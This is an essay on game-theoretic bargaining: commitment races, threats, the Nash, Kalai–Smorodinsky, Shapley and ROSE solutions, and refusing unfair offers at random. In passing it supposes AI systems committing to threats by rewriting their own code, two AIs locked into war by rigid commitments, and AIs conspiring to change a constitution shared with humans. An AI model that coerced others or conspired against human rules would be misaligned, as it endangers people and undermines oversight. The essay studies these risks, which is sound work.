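If ignorance can be an advantage, it seems to matter who commits first. Readers of *The Blackmail Equation* disagreed about whether committing first means anything. One held that if the baron commits first, a later commitment by the countess is worthless, because she already knows that he will carry out his threat. Another replied that nobody commits first, because an agent's source code already fixes what she will do, and later she can only reveal it. A third reconciled the two views by interpreting committing first as getting the other player to learn of one's commitment before he has settled his own policy.

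Kokotajlo's *The “Commitment Races” problem* (2019) also separates being "first" from acting earlier. In his account, who is first depends on what each agent has learned about the other by the time she chooses. Suppose the baron writes his program on Monday and the countess writes hers on Tuesday. If he chose his program by predicting hers, and she wrote hers without looking at his, then he adapted to her and she was first. If she looked at his program before writing hers, and he took no account of her, then he was first.

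Samin sees no reason for an agent to respond differently depending on when she learns something. She can make the decision she would have wanted to make, using or ignoring the information as suits her. An updateless agent reasons this way, which protects her from an opponent who has merely acted sooner while predicting her response. But the opponent can reason the same way. As a reader of Samin's post objects, victims and threateners face the same choice between adapting to the other side and refusing to adapt. Each would like to refuse while the other adapts.

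Anthony DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that being updateless therefore doesn't remove the problem. If two updateless agents both ignore information about each other's demands to protect their bargaining positions, they are in effect playing Chicken simultaneously. With the payoffs above, each will commit to being a Hawk if she thinks the chance of the other doing so is below one in 51. If both think so, both will commit and get −100. This can happen even to intelligent agents if they start from different beliefs about each other.

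Some models define the order of commitments exactly. In *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, players commit themselves in a fixed sequence, and an earlier commitment can be conditional on later ones. The outcome can be found by working backwards from the end of the game. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes a different model, the commitment game, in which players first make commitments and then act. In a 2010 version by Ehud Kalai and colleagues, each player's commitment can depend on the others' commitments, and mutual cooperation becomes a stable equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. This requires players to reveal their commitments, which may be impractical. Neither model determines which of two agents counts as first if each can choose how much to find out about the other.

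### Whether commitment races are a danger

A commitment race occurs when agents hurry to commit themselves before they learn what others have committed to. Kokotajlo argues that such races endanger "consequentialists", his term for agents who consider only the expected results of their acts and not, for example, whether someone created their present options in order to exploit them. Such agents make threats whenever they expect others to give in, and give in whenever someone else has already made a credible threat. Each therefore wants to commit early, but an agent who does so knows less about the world and the other agents, and may commit to something disastrous. In one of his examples, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying slightly differently. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

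Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may fail to foresee this and choose better commitments, because the pressure to commit early applies before they have had time to become wise. He is also not very reassured that people seldom carry out devastating threats, since an AI system might be able to bind itself by changing its own code, prove to others that it had done so, and worry less about retaliation or its reputation. He doesn't claim that disaster is the likely outcome. His essay contains no formal model, and he describes it as strong claims, vaguely stated and weakly held.

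Samin thinks that sufficiently intelligent agents will hardly ever get into commitment races. His agents often give in to threats, but just rarely enough that threatening them doesn't help the threatener, so an opponent who understands them gains nothing by committing early. Yudkowsky takes a similar view. According to DiGiovanni, Yudkowsky reasons partly that if the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has a solution, we should expect dividing a sum of money to have one too.

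DiGiovanni thinks these problems are too different for that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and need only a reliable way to achieve it. In a bargaining problem, they disagree about which of several efficient outcomes to choose. For example, a Hawk wants 5, while a Dove would settle for 3 each. Greater intelligence helps players achieve an outcome they both prefer, but it doesn't obviously make them want the same outcome when they're bargaining.

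He also argues that refusing unfair demands solves the problem only if opponents adapt to this policy or nearly all of them adopt it too. An agent who has decided not to adapt to her opponents can't simply assume that they will adapt to her. Nearly all capable agents would probably adopt the policy only if they shared much more than a decision theory. Two followers of FDT can still model the situation differently or take different facts as evidence about each other. There is also no single best way to bargain that all of them would discover, because what works depends on whom an agent has to deal with. Agents with different histories may therefore learn different methods.

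Experience may also favour refusing less strongly than it first appears to. DiGiovanni accepts that agents do well if others observe their policy and treat them better as a result. But this gives them no reason to make the same sacrifice when the other side committed itself before it could observe anything. He still expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more opponents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one, but he thinks others rule it out too confidently.

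This objection is hard to answer because nobody has yet derived the behaviour that Samin predicts from a formal version of logical decision theory (LDT). When a reader of his post asked whether anyone could, another recalled Yudkowsky saying at a party that this was an open problem. We can calculate exactly when a threat benefits the threatener, but the claim that intelligent agents will all choose policies that make threats unprofitable is informal. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) formally models how such agents might fail. It examines players who submit programs that read each other's code but fail to coordinate on an equilibrium. Earlier work on such programs had focused mainly on the equilibria.

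Other proposals try to limit the damage when commitments clash. In *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, two agents commit to shares of a pie without looking at each other's commitments. If both claim 51 per cent, each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49 per cent, plus half a point for every point by which her own final share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 per cent. Unlike in the nuclear game, each agent loses little in a small clash, but the losses grow quickly as the claims rise. Claims of 60 per cent would leave each agent with 20 per cent, and claims of two thirds would leave nothing. The author originally thought that agents could avoid large clashes by not simulating each other until they had committed. He now claims only that the rule stops a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

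*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes another safeguard, for agents built on large language models. An agent's owner gives it a surrogate goal, such as preventing some harmless act, and makes it care about this as much as about preventing a real harm. A threatener can then threaten the harmless act and expect the same response, and if negotiations fail and he carries out the threat, the owner loses nothing she values. He has less reason to resist a surrogate goal than a policy of never giving in, because the goal doesn't make him worse off. For the safeguard to work, he has to believe that the agent has this goal. He also has no reason to prefer the harmless threat unless the agent is at least slightly more likely to give in to it than to the real one.

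In the nuclear game, the substitute would also have to hurt the threatener as much as Nuke does. If he could carry out a harmless threat without losing any points and then get the 1 point for mutual defection, he would do better by threatening than by making a deal whenever more than half of his victims gave in. With Nuke, more than 98 per cent would have to give in.

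## Which division of the gains is fair

Players who can cooperate reliably still have to agree on terms. In the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma the terms seem obvious, because mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and nothing distinguishes one player from the other. They are less obvious once the payoffs differ. Suppose Alice would get 6 by defecting alone, while Bob would still get only 5. These are the payoffs, with Alice's first:

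| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | (3, 3) | (0, 5) |
| **Alice defects** | (6, 0) | (1, 1) |

Each player still does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If they can agree on lotteries, the Pareto frontier runs in straight lines from (0, 5) to (3, 3) and from (3, 3) to (6, 0). Every point on it between (1, 4.33) and (5, 1) is at least as good for both players as mutual defection. Of these points, Alice likes (5, 1) best, and Bob likes (1, 4.33) best. They could reach (5, 1) on average with a lottery in which both cooperate with probability 1/3 and otherwise only Alice defects.

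Mutual cooperation still gives each of them 3, but that doesn't mean they benefit equally. A utility scale represents one person's preferences, and its zero and unit are arbitrary. If all of Bob's payoffs were multiplied by 10, they would represent the same preferences, but (3, 3) would become (3, 30).

### Problems that Yudkowsky could not solve

In 2009 Yudkowsky posted a list of problems for which he had no general theory. One of them came from Robin Hanson. Ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote, and six of them agree to take a sixth each. Two of the six then offer an eighth each to the four who have nothing, and keep a quarter each. The members of this new group all gain, so they outvote the other four. But two of the agents with an eighth can now join the four who have just lost everything, and these six can take a sixth each.

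This can go on forever, because the six agents with the smallest shares never have more than 60 per cent of the pie between them, so they can always vote themselves the whole pie and each get more. Game theorists say such a game has an empty core, meaning that for every outcome, some group could make all its members better off by acting on its own. Hanson had used the example to suggest that AI systems could not conspire to change a constitution they shared with humans, because any new pact would collapse in turn. Yudkowsky did not intend to rely on such a collapse.

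Yudkowsky was also unsure what agents should do when their choices depend on each other's but they face different options. Each wants to cooperate only if the other's cooperation depends on hers, which leads to a regress. In the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can stop the regress by expecting the other to reach the same conclusion she does. Without symmetry she can't rely on this, and he knew of no other general way to stop the regress.

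Programs that read each other's code don't solve this problem either. Vladimir Slepnev, who discovered that two FairBots cooperate, argued in a forum discussion that fairness and enforcement are separate issues. Such programs can enforce an agreement, but someone still has to decide which one.

Slepnev gave an example in which two programs each output a whole number. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each program's owner gets its number in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. Suppose one program outputs 5 against a copy of itself and gives the best reply to any program that always outputs the same number. The other player can then submit a program that always outputs 9, and the first program will output 1. Slepnev also reasoned that if a program played every game well, we could find the fair outcome of any game by having the program play itself, so he thought such a program was very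 unlikely.

### The Nash solution

Economists often approach the problem by listing conditions that a fair division should meet and working out which divisions meet them. Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), did this for two parties. Let (d₁, d₂) be the disagreement point, the payoffs they receive if bargaining fails. Among the outcomes (x, y) that leave neither party worse off than this, the Nash solution is the one that maximizes the product of their gains:

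(x − d₁)(y − d₂)

It is the only solution that meets four conditions:

- **Pareto optimality:** no other feasible outcome is better for one player and at least as good for the other.
- **Scale invariance:** changing the zero or the unit of a player's utility doesn't change which outcome the solution selects.
- **Symmetry:** if the players' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** removing outcomes that the solution did not select makes no difference.

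We can show why these conditions lead to a product by starting with the outcome that maximizes it. We choose units so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and this outcome is (1, 1). No feasible outcome can then lie above the line x + y = 2, because mixing a small chance of it with (1, 1) would give a higher product. In a larger problem where every outcome on or below that line is feasible, the first and third conditions select (1, 1) because the problem is symmetric. Removing the extra outcomes brings back the original problem, and by the fourth condition (1, 1) is still the solution.

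In Alice and Bob's dilemma, the disagreement point is mutual defection, (1, 1). At (3, 3) each gains 2, so the product of their gains is 4. If they move towards Alice's favourite outcome, she gains a further t and Bob loses t, so the product falls to 4 − t². If they move the other way, Alice loses more than Bob gains, and the product falls faster. The Nash solution, which maximizes this product, is therefore (3, 3). The larger reward that Alice could get by defecting alone does not increase her share.

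### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed an alternative in 1975. It depends on each player's ideal payoff, which is the most she could get without leaving the other worse off than at the disagreement point. Let U₁ and U₂ be the ideal payoffs. The solution is the point on the Pareto frontier where

(x − d₁)/(U₁ − d₁) = (y − d₂)/(U₂ − d₂)

so that each player gets the same fraction of her greatest possible gain. Alice's ideal payoff is 5, a gain of 4, and Bob's is 4.33, a gain of 3.33. The solution gives each of them six elevenths of that gain, which leaves Alice with 3.18 and Bob with 2.82. They could reach this by both cooperating 94 per cent of the time and having Alice defect alone otherwise.

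This solution keeps Nash's first three conditions but gives up the fourth. Suppose a law forbids any agreement that gives Alice more than 4. The original agreement, 3.18 for her and 2.82 for him, is still legal, but her greatest possible gain has fallen from 4 to 3, so the solution moves to 2.88 for her and 3.08 for him. She loses 0.3 even though the law only forbids agreements that the solution hadn't chosen. The Nash solution stays at (3, 3).

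In place of the fourth condition, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution satisfies individual monotonicity: if more outcomes become feasible and the other player's ideal payoff doesn't change, a player never ends up worse off. The Nash solution can violate this condition. Suppose the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the frontier runs in straight lines from (0, 10) through (7.5, 7.5) to (10, 0). Both solutions select (7.5, 7.5). If (10, 7) also becomes feasible, both ideal payoffs are still 10, and Bob can now get more than before at most levels of Alice's payoff. But the Nash solution moves to (10, 7), so Bob's payoff falls from 7.5 to 7. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each of them 7.69.

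Which condition to keep depends on whether the outcomes a player might have hoped for should strengthen her claim. Treutlein prefers the Nash solution, partly because of an example in which three people divide one unit of utility between their goals, and two of them want exactly the same thing. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives half to the shared goal and half to the third person's, while the Nash solution gives the shared goal two thirds. Treutlein thinks that two people should count for more than one. But if we count goals instead of people, half each seems just as fair.

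### The Shapley value

With three or more players, any group may be able to do something on its own. The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, takes this into account. It needs a game with transferable utility, in which the players can pay each other in something like money that they all value linearly. A single number, v(S), can then represent the total that a coalition S could obtain. In a game with n players, player i receives

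φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every coalition S that doesn't include her, and |S| is the number of its members. This formula has a simple interpretation. The players enter a room one at a time in random order, and each receives what she adds to the total that those already in the room could obtain. Her Shapley value is her average over all possible orders. With two players, each gets what she could obtain alone plus half of what they gain by working together. The Nash solution gives the same result if those amounts are the disagreement point.

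The Shapley value is also the only rule that meets four conditions. The players share out the whole total, identical players get the same amount, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and if the players play two unrelated games, each gets the sum of what she would have got in the two separately. Under this rule, you can't change the unit of one player's utility on its own, because v(S) adds the members' payoffs together.

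In Hanson's voting problem, ten agents divide a pie by majority vote. If they enter a room one at a time in random order, the sixth turns a minority into a majority, and so adds the whole pie. Each agent has a one in ten chance of being sixth, so each gets a tenth. That looks fair, but any six of them could still vote to take everything.

Even when the core isn't empty, a solution may lie outside it. In another of Treutlein's examples, three players get 3 each without a deal, and the Nash solution gives them 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67. The third player gets the most while doing nothing for the other two, who could get 5 each by dealing only with each other. An outcome of 5, 5 and 3 would be in the core.

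### How threats change the division

The Nash solution depends on what would happen if bargaining failed, so a player can gain by changing that outcome. Suppose Alice and Bob have to split 10 and value money linearly. If failure leaves both with nothing, the Nash solution gives them 5 each. If failure instead costs Alice 2 and Bob 10, the disagreement point is (−2, −10). The solution then maximizes (x + 2)(20 − x), where x is Alice's share, which gives 9 to Alice and 1 to Bob.

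In general, Alice gets (10 + d₁ − d₂)/2. Her share rises by half a unit for each unit of harm that failure to agree would do to Bob, and falls by half a unit for each unit it would do to her. A threat therefore benefits her if carrying it out would hurt him more than it would hurt her.

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to cover threats. Each player first commits to a threat to carry out if they fail to agree, chosen for its effect on the final division. They then bargain, with the outcome of these threats as the disagreement point. When utility is linear in money, Alice wants to maximize d₁ − d₂ and Bob wants to minimize it, so their choice of threats is a zero-sum game. The forum post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* describes the same pattern with more players, where each of two opposing coalitions tries to maximize its own utility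 minus the other's.

By this reasoning, Nuke makes no difference in the symmetric nuclear game. It leaves both players with −100, and the Nash solution with that disagreement point is still (3, 3). The baron gets 5 from the same weapon because the countess treats his rule as fixed, whereas Nash's players keep bargaining and are equally anxious to avoid a breakdown. But if a breakdown would leave Alice with −10 and Bob with −100, the Nash solution is (5, 0), the same outcome as successful blackmail.

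A threat can even leave its victim worse off than if the two had never bargained. In an example from Treutlein, two players get 3 each at the Nash equilibrium. One of them can threaten an act that would leave him with 2 and the other with −3. With this as the disagreement point, the threatener gets 4.75 and the victim 2.5. (Treutlein reports 5.5 and 2.75, which are their gains over the disagreement point.)

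One of Nash's axioms for threats is that a player never benefits from having fewer options. The countess is a counterexample, since she gets 0 from her blackmailer but would get 1 if she could only defect. Schelling's examples of people who gain by limiting their options also conflict with it. The axiom is more plausible if both players choose their threats simultaneously and neither can respond to the other's.

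Nash's players must also be able to commit to threats they would rather not carry out. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) develop a suggestion of Nash's about which equilibrium to expect in his game, then apply similar reasoning to repeated games with contracts, where enforcing threats is much less of a problem. This makes Nash's prediction more credible, but it doesn't show that the resulting division is fair. Treutlein thinks rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion, and so shouldn't use an opponent's threat as the disagreement point.

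### The ROSE value

Treutlein recommends looking at the ROSE value, a solution designed to resist threats. A LessWrong contributor called Diffractor proposed it in 2022. In the simplest case, only Bob can act, and Alice can only pay him. Suppose Bob's favourite act is worth 40 to him and nothing to Alice, and another act is worth 30 to each of them. Alice pays him 10 to choose the second act, plus a token amount so that he prefers it. He ends up with about 40 and she with about 20.

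Suppose Bob has a third act, worth 35 to him and −45 to her. In Nash's theory of threats, he would threaten to choose it, and he would get 70 while she would get −10. The ROSE value doesn't change, because Bob would never choose this act for its own sake.

Diffractor proved that in this simple case no other solution meets all five of these conditions. Each player gets at least what she could guarantee alone, the players waste nothing, and duplicating an act makes no difference. Bob never loses by having more acts to choose from. Finally, the division doesn't change if the players can threaten each other with buttons that destroy the other player's utility without reducing their own.

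When both players can act, the ROSE value averages two imaginary negotiations. In one of them Alice has the initiative:

1. She chooses an act, knowing that Bob will make whatever reply is best for him.
2. She pays him just enough to make the reply that maximizes their total instead. Let A be the most she can keep for herself in this way.
3. Bob proposes that they choose the pair of acts with the highest total of all, M. He gives her A and keeps M − A.

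In the other negotiation, Bob has the initiative and can keep B. On average, Alice gets (M + A − B)/2 and Bob gets (M + B − A)/2. With more players, the calculation averages over every order in which they could have the initiative, hence the name Random-Order Surplus Extraction. Diffractor first tried combining the two-player version with the Shapley value, but this could leave a player with less than he could guarantee alone.

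Suppose the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in the symmetric dilemma are dollars. The highest total is 6. If Alice has the initiative, she defects. Bob would get 1 by defecting too, so she pays him 1 to cooperate and keeps 4. If she cooperated instead, she could keep only 1. A is therefore 4, and so is B, which gives each player 3. Adding Nuke changes nothing, because neither player would choose it as an opening move. A button that makes Bob lose $100 wouldn't help Alice either. It would lower their total by as much as it lowered what he could get by refusing her payment, so A would stay the same.

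Conditional threats do change the ROSE value. Suppose Alice alone can open with nuclear blackmail. Bob's best reply is to cooperate and get 0, which raises A from 4 to 5 and moves the ROSE value to 3.5 for her and 2.5 for him. She wouldn't gain any more if the weapon were ten times worse, whereas in Nash's theory a more harmful threat can gain more. But in this example Nash's theory would leave both players with 3, because Nuke hurts them equally. So the ROSE value isn't more resistant to threats than Nash's theory in every game.

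When the players can't pay each other, Diffractor tests each point on the frontier using an imaginary currency. The slope of the frontier at the point sets the exchange rate between the players' utilities. The point qualifies if averaging the outcomes of the two negotiations at that rate gives that same point. If the players only have to agree on an outcome, a player with the initiative takes her ideal payoff and the other gets what remains.

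If Alice and Bob are splitting 10, they still get 5 each when Alice would lose 2 and Bob would lose 10 if they failed to agree. The disagreement point, which is what each player gets without a deal, affects the split only by limiting what a player can demand. If Alice could get 4 by walking away and Bob would get nothing, Bob could not demand more than 6, and the split would be 7 for Alice and 3 for Bob.

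More than one point may qualify. In the dilemma where Alice's temptation is 6, the frontier between (3, 3) and (6, 0) has an exchange rate of one to one, and the payoffs add up to 6. Alice takes 5 and leaves 1 when she has the initiative, and Bob takes 4.33 and leaves 1.67 when he has it. Averaging these outcomes gives her 3.33 and him 2.67, a point on this part of the frontier that qualifies. The exchange rate on the other part gives (3, 3), which also qualifies. Diffractor suggests that the players could bargain again over which point to choose. The gap between the points should shrink with each round, but there is no proof that it does.

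Diffractor proved several general results for games with payments. The ROSE value wastes nothing, gives each player at least what she could guarantee alone, and changes only slightly if the payoffs change slightly. It also stays the same if players are given buttons that destroy utility and that they lose nothing by pressing. Diffractor later found a proof that, for two players who can both act, only the ROSE value meets certain conditions, but did not think the conditions were obvious enough. It is still a conjecture that every game without payments has a point that qualifies. Diffractor also has not derived the ROSE value from assumptions about how rational agents choose. In a later comment, Diffractor described another rule that provably avoids the problem with conditional threats, but said that much work remained.

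### Whether rationality is enough

Two of Nash's conditions look like requirements of rationality. Players who leave gains unclaimed could both do better, and a player has no reason to accept less than they would get at the disagreement point. But every point between (1, 4.33) and (5, 1) on Alice and Bob's frontier meets both conditions.

Without the symmetry condition, the remaining conditions allow any solution that maximizes (x − d₁)^α (y − d₂)^(1−α), where α is a number between 0 and 1 that represents Alice's bargaining power. If the two players are splitting 10 and both get nothing if they fail to agree, Alice gets 10α, which could be any amount between 0 and 10. Schelling (1980) argued for abandoning symmetry in game theory in an appendix to *Strategy of Conflict*. Two players in identical positions may both expect an unequal division, perhaps because of custom, and neither can then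 gain by demanding more.

Another approach is to model the negotiation and work out what rational players would do. In a model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, the players take turns making offers. Suppose that each time a player rejects an offer, the talks have a small chance of collapsing, which leaves both with nothing. If the players are splitting 10 and the chance of collapse is 10 per cent, the player who makes the first offer gets 5.26. If it is 1 per cent, she gets 5.03. As the chance approaches zero, the split approaches the Nash solution.

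This does derive a division from rational choice, but only by fixing the rules of the negotiation. If the players are impatient instead, and each round of delay reduces Alice's share by 1 per cent and Bob's by 2 per cent, she gets about two thirds. The original description of two people splitting 10 doesn't specify who makes offers or how patient they are. A participant in the discussion with Slepnev suggested that some bargaining games may have no definite answer because they leave out facts like these.

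Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, treats a division as a social norm that people can depart from at a cost, and asks which norms a society could sustain most easily. The answer depends on what one assumes about these costs, and may be the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution or an equal split of the money.

People who know several solutions can also choose the one that suits them. Nalebuff (2019) describes a negotiation over savings of $5 million, in which one party was 2,000 times larger than the other and could buy ingredients much more cheaply. One can compare the parties by what each gains or by what each gives up relative to its ideal outcome. Nalebuff observes that when the two comparisons lead to different divisions, each side picks the one that favours it.

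Treutlein considers agents who can't communicate and have to guess which compromise others will choose. The Nash solution may be the natural guess because its formula is simple and because several sets of axioms and models of negotiation lead to it. Treutlein also found more than ten times as many papers on it as on its rival, but acknowledges that this may be because it came first and Nash is better known. The number of papers would help people who have read the same economics guess each other's choice, but not agents who developed their ideas independently.

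### When utilities are private or cannot be compared

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions don't require anyone to compare Alice's utility with Bob's, because changing the unit of either scale doesn't change the chosen outcome. They therefore leave no way to give someone more because she needs it more. In 1977 Kalai studied solutions that keep the players' gains in a fixed ratio, such as one to one. These require a common scale, which someone has to choose.

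One way to try to put people's utilities on a common scale is to adjust them until each person's utilities vary equally across the possible outcomes. Choosing the outcome with the highest total on this scale can leave one person worse off than they would be without a compromise. In an example from Treutlein, two players get 0 each without a compromise, and this method selects an outcome that gives the first player −1 and the second 3, so the first would do better to refuse.

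Scale invariance also has a drawback when people differ in their attitudes to risk. Suppose Alice values money linearly, while Bob's utility is the square root of the amount he receives, so he would take a certain 5 over an even chance of 10 or nothing. If they are dividing 10 and both get nothing unless they agree, the Nash solution gives Bob 3.33 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives him 3.82. He gets less than half because he is more averse to risk than Alice.

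If his preferences are private, he has a reason to hide this. By claiming to value money linearly, he can get 5 under either solution. Alice has a similar incentive to appear more willing to take risks than she is. An equal split of the money doesn't depend on such claims, but it works only when they are dividing money and ignores how much either of them values it.

Agents may also lose part of the gains because they don't know what others want. Treutlein models agents who each have one of two goals and can spend resources on either. The gains are largest when each agent thinks another is equally likely to have either goal, and they shrink as the probability that the other agent has a different goal falls. If the benefit of spending on a goal grows with the square root of the resources, halving this probability cuts the gains to roughly a quarter.

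Alice and Bob may fail to agree even if they know each other's preferences exactly and are both willing to cooperate. In the dilemma where her temptation payoff is 6, she could claim 3.18, her payoff under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, while he claims 3, his payoff under the Nash solution. No point on the frontier satisfies both claims.

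## Bargaining when the parties disagree about fairness

Alice thinks her fair share is 3.18, and Bob thinks it is 3. If he accepts her division, other people have a reason to adopt ideas of fairness that favour themselves. If he refuses, both defect and each gets 1. Yudkowsky has proposed that agents in such cases accept unfair bargains, but only in a way that leaves the other side with less than what they consider its fair share.

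### From smaller deals to random refusals

Yudkowsky first suggested this in 2013, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Two players who can read each other's code play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 2 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. They get 12 each by always cooperating and 8 each by always defecting. Suppose one player will agree only to a deal in which he defects in one round and the other player never does, which gives him 14 and her 9. She would get 1 more by accepting than if they both always defected. Yudkowsky thinks she should refuse, because anyone who could predict her acceptance would offer her nothing better.

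But the other player may honestly believe that 12 each favours her too much, and that she should get 11 and he 13. (With these payoffs he could get at most 12.67 if she gets 11, but the argument doesn't depend on this.) Yudkowsky suggests that they could settle on 10 for her and 11 for him, which both prefer to 8. Neither gains by holding a different idea of fairness, since he would have got 12 by accepting hers and she would have got 11 by accepting his. To find such a compromise, each player can list outcomes, starting with the one they consider fair and getting steadily worse for both, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98). They settle where the two lists meet.

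Stuart Armstrong proposed in the comments that each player should get what the other considers fair. Here that means 11 for her and 12 for him, which is better for both than (10, 11). But a player's claim would then affect only the other's payoff, so he could claim more and leave her with less without losing anything himself. Under Yudkowsky's version, he loses a little for each extra point he claims. *Cooperative Oracles*, a forum post from 2017, extends the idea to any number of players by giving each a set of outcomes that she doesn't regard as exploitation.

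When no smaller deal is available and a player can only accept or refuse an offer, she can create the same incentive by refusing at random. *Ultimatum Game*, a 2016 reference page, describes this version and adds that Yudkowsky was responding to a proof by Armstrong. The proof showed that no bargaining solution can both lie on the Pareto frontier and give players no reason to misrepresent their utilities, so a solution that keeps players honest has to waste some of the possible gains.

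Yudkowsky later used the random version in *planecrash*, a work of fiction he co-wrote, where children learn it while dividing twelve sweets. *Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes the passage and adapts it to $10. The children learn that a refusal is not a punishment, because an unfair offer may be an honest mistake. In 2024 Mikhail Samin extended the rule to threats. His agents work out the fair result and try to agree on it. If the other side insists on something else, they give in just rarely enough that the other side would have done better to accept the fair result.

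### The Ultimatum game

In the Ultimatum game, a proposer offers a way to split $10, and a responder accepts or refuses it. If she refuses, both get nothing. A responder who follows causal decision theory (CDT) accepts any positive amount, so a proposer who expects this and must offer whole dollars will offer $1.

Suppose the responder thinks that $5 each is fair, and he offers her x dollars, where x is less than 5. He keeps 10 − x if she accepts. If she accepts with probability p, he expects p(10 − x), and this is less than 5 if

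p < 5/(10 − x)

These are the limits for each offer, with what she gets on average if she accepts about that often:

| Offer to her | She accepts with probability just under | Her average |
|---|---|---|
| **$4** | 5/6, or 83% | $3.33 |
| **$3** | 5/7, or 71% | $2.14 |
| **$2** | 5/8, or 62.5% | $1.25 |
| **$1** | 5/9, or 56% | $0.56 |

At each limit, the proposer expects exactly $5. The responder therefore stays slightly below the limit, and further below it for lower offers, so that the proposer's expected payoff falls as his offer falls.

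This costs her much less than refusing every unfair offer. Suppose some proposers would offer her $4 if they expected her to accept. She gets $4 from each of them if she always accepts. If she follows the rule, some of them will offer $5 instead, and she gets $3.33 on average from the rest. She gains if more than 40 per cent of them raise their offers. If she refused every offer of $4, she would gain only if more than 80 per cent did.

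Human responders refuse more often than the rule requires. *Ultimatum Game* reports one set of results in which they accepted $4 in 79 per cent of cases, $3 in 45 per cent and $1 in 20 per cent. It suggests that this harshness may make sense if other responders are too lenient. Suppose most responders accept $3 with a probability of 70 per cent, which gives a proposer $4.90 on average. If more than one responder in 14 accepts it 90 per cent of the time, a proposer who can't tell them apart averages more than $5 by offering everyone $3. A responder who stays just below the limit therefore deters greed only if nearly all the others do the same, or if proposers can see which policy she follows.

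### Chicken and the nuclear game

The same calculation works for threats. Suppose a threatener gets G if his victim gives in and loses L if she refuses, while a fair agreement would get him F. Threatening her is worse for him than a fair agreement if she gives in with a probability below

(F + L)/(G + L)

In Samin's game of Chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and the one who swerves loses 1. Both get 0 if both swerve and lose 100 if neither does. Samin treats 2 each as fair, because the drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves. If one driver commits himself to going straight, the limit on the other's probability of swerving is 102/105, so she swerves about 97 per cent of the time. She then loses about 3.8 on average, compared with 1 if she always swerved and 100 if she never did.

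In the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, F is 3, G is 5 and L is 100, so the limit is 103/105. This is also the share of victims who must give in before a threatener gains by committing himself. A victim who gives in with probability just below this limit gets 0 when she gives in and −100 when she refuses, an average of about −1.9. She would get 0 by always giving in, so she loses about 1.9 points on average each time someone threatens her despite the deterrent.

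She loses much less under the random rule than by refusing every threat, which benefits her only if more than 97.1 per cent of threats depend on her policy. The random rule benefits her overall if more than about 39 per cent do, because she gets 3 from a deal in place of each threat she deters and loses only 1.9 on average from each of the others.

The difficulty is that she has to carry out the refusals. Once a threat has arrived and the dice roll calls for refusal, she could ignore the roll and get 0 instead of −100, and few people would notice. Even a victim who follows the rule has a 37 per cent chance of giving in to 52 threats in a row. Her record therefore shows very little about her policy, and the threatener has to learn it from her code or other reliable evidence.

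*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes a trial of the method at work, where the stakes were lower. Its author told an employer that the chance of staying in the job would be 100 per cent after the highest performance rating, 90 per cent after an average one, 70 per cent after a below-average one and 50 per cent after a formal warning about performance. The rating was average, a ten-sided die came up six, and the author stayed. The employer didn't watch the roll and declined an offer to make it verifiable. A reader warned that in most jobs people would see this as playing games.

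### When both sides are sincere

A deal can fail under this rule even if nobody is greedy. Suppose the proposer and the responder each sincerely think $6 is their fair share. He offers her $4 and would keep $6. She thinks he deserves only $4, so she accepts with a probability just under 4/6 and refuses about a third of the time. On average, he gets about $4, she gets about $2.67, and about $3.33 is lost.

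They could do better if he knew her view. She would accept an offer of $5 with a probability just under 4/5, so the offer is worth about $4 to each of them on average. He can make it without rewarding what he sees as her greed, because he thinks she deserves $4. They would still waste $2 on average.

The loss depends on how much the players' ideas of fairness differ. If each player claimed $5.10, the responder would refuse about 4 per cent of the time, but if each claimed $7, the responder would refuse 57 per cent of the time. Alice and Bob disagree only mildly. If Alice proposes the division that gives her 3.18, Bob accepts with a probability just under 11/12. He then averages 2.67, compared with 2.82 if he always accepted.

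People could reduce these losses by adjusting their ideas of fairness, as the children in *planecrash* do over many games. A reader of Samin's post asked whether adjusting would make people exploitable again, but worried that without it, the losses in complicated negotiations could be almost as bad as those from refusing every unfair offer. Samin answered that adjusting makes sense for children who are still learning things such as how much effort a task takes someone else. He thinks agents with nothing in common should probably not adjust, and certainly not towards an unequal division.

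The rule leaves a greedy proposer almost as well off as a fair one, so he gains by persisting if there is even a small chance that the responder will accept his view of fairness after enough failed deals. She can safely change her view in response to facts that he didn't create, such as evidence that his share of the work was harder than hers, but she rewards his persistence if she changes it because he persists.

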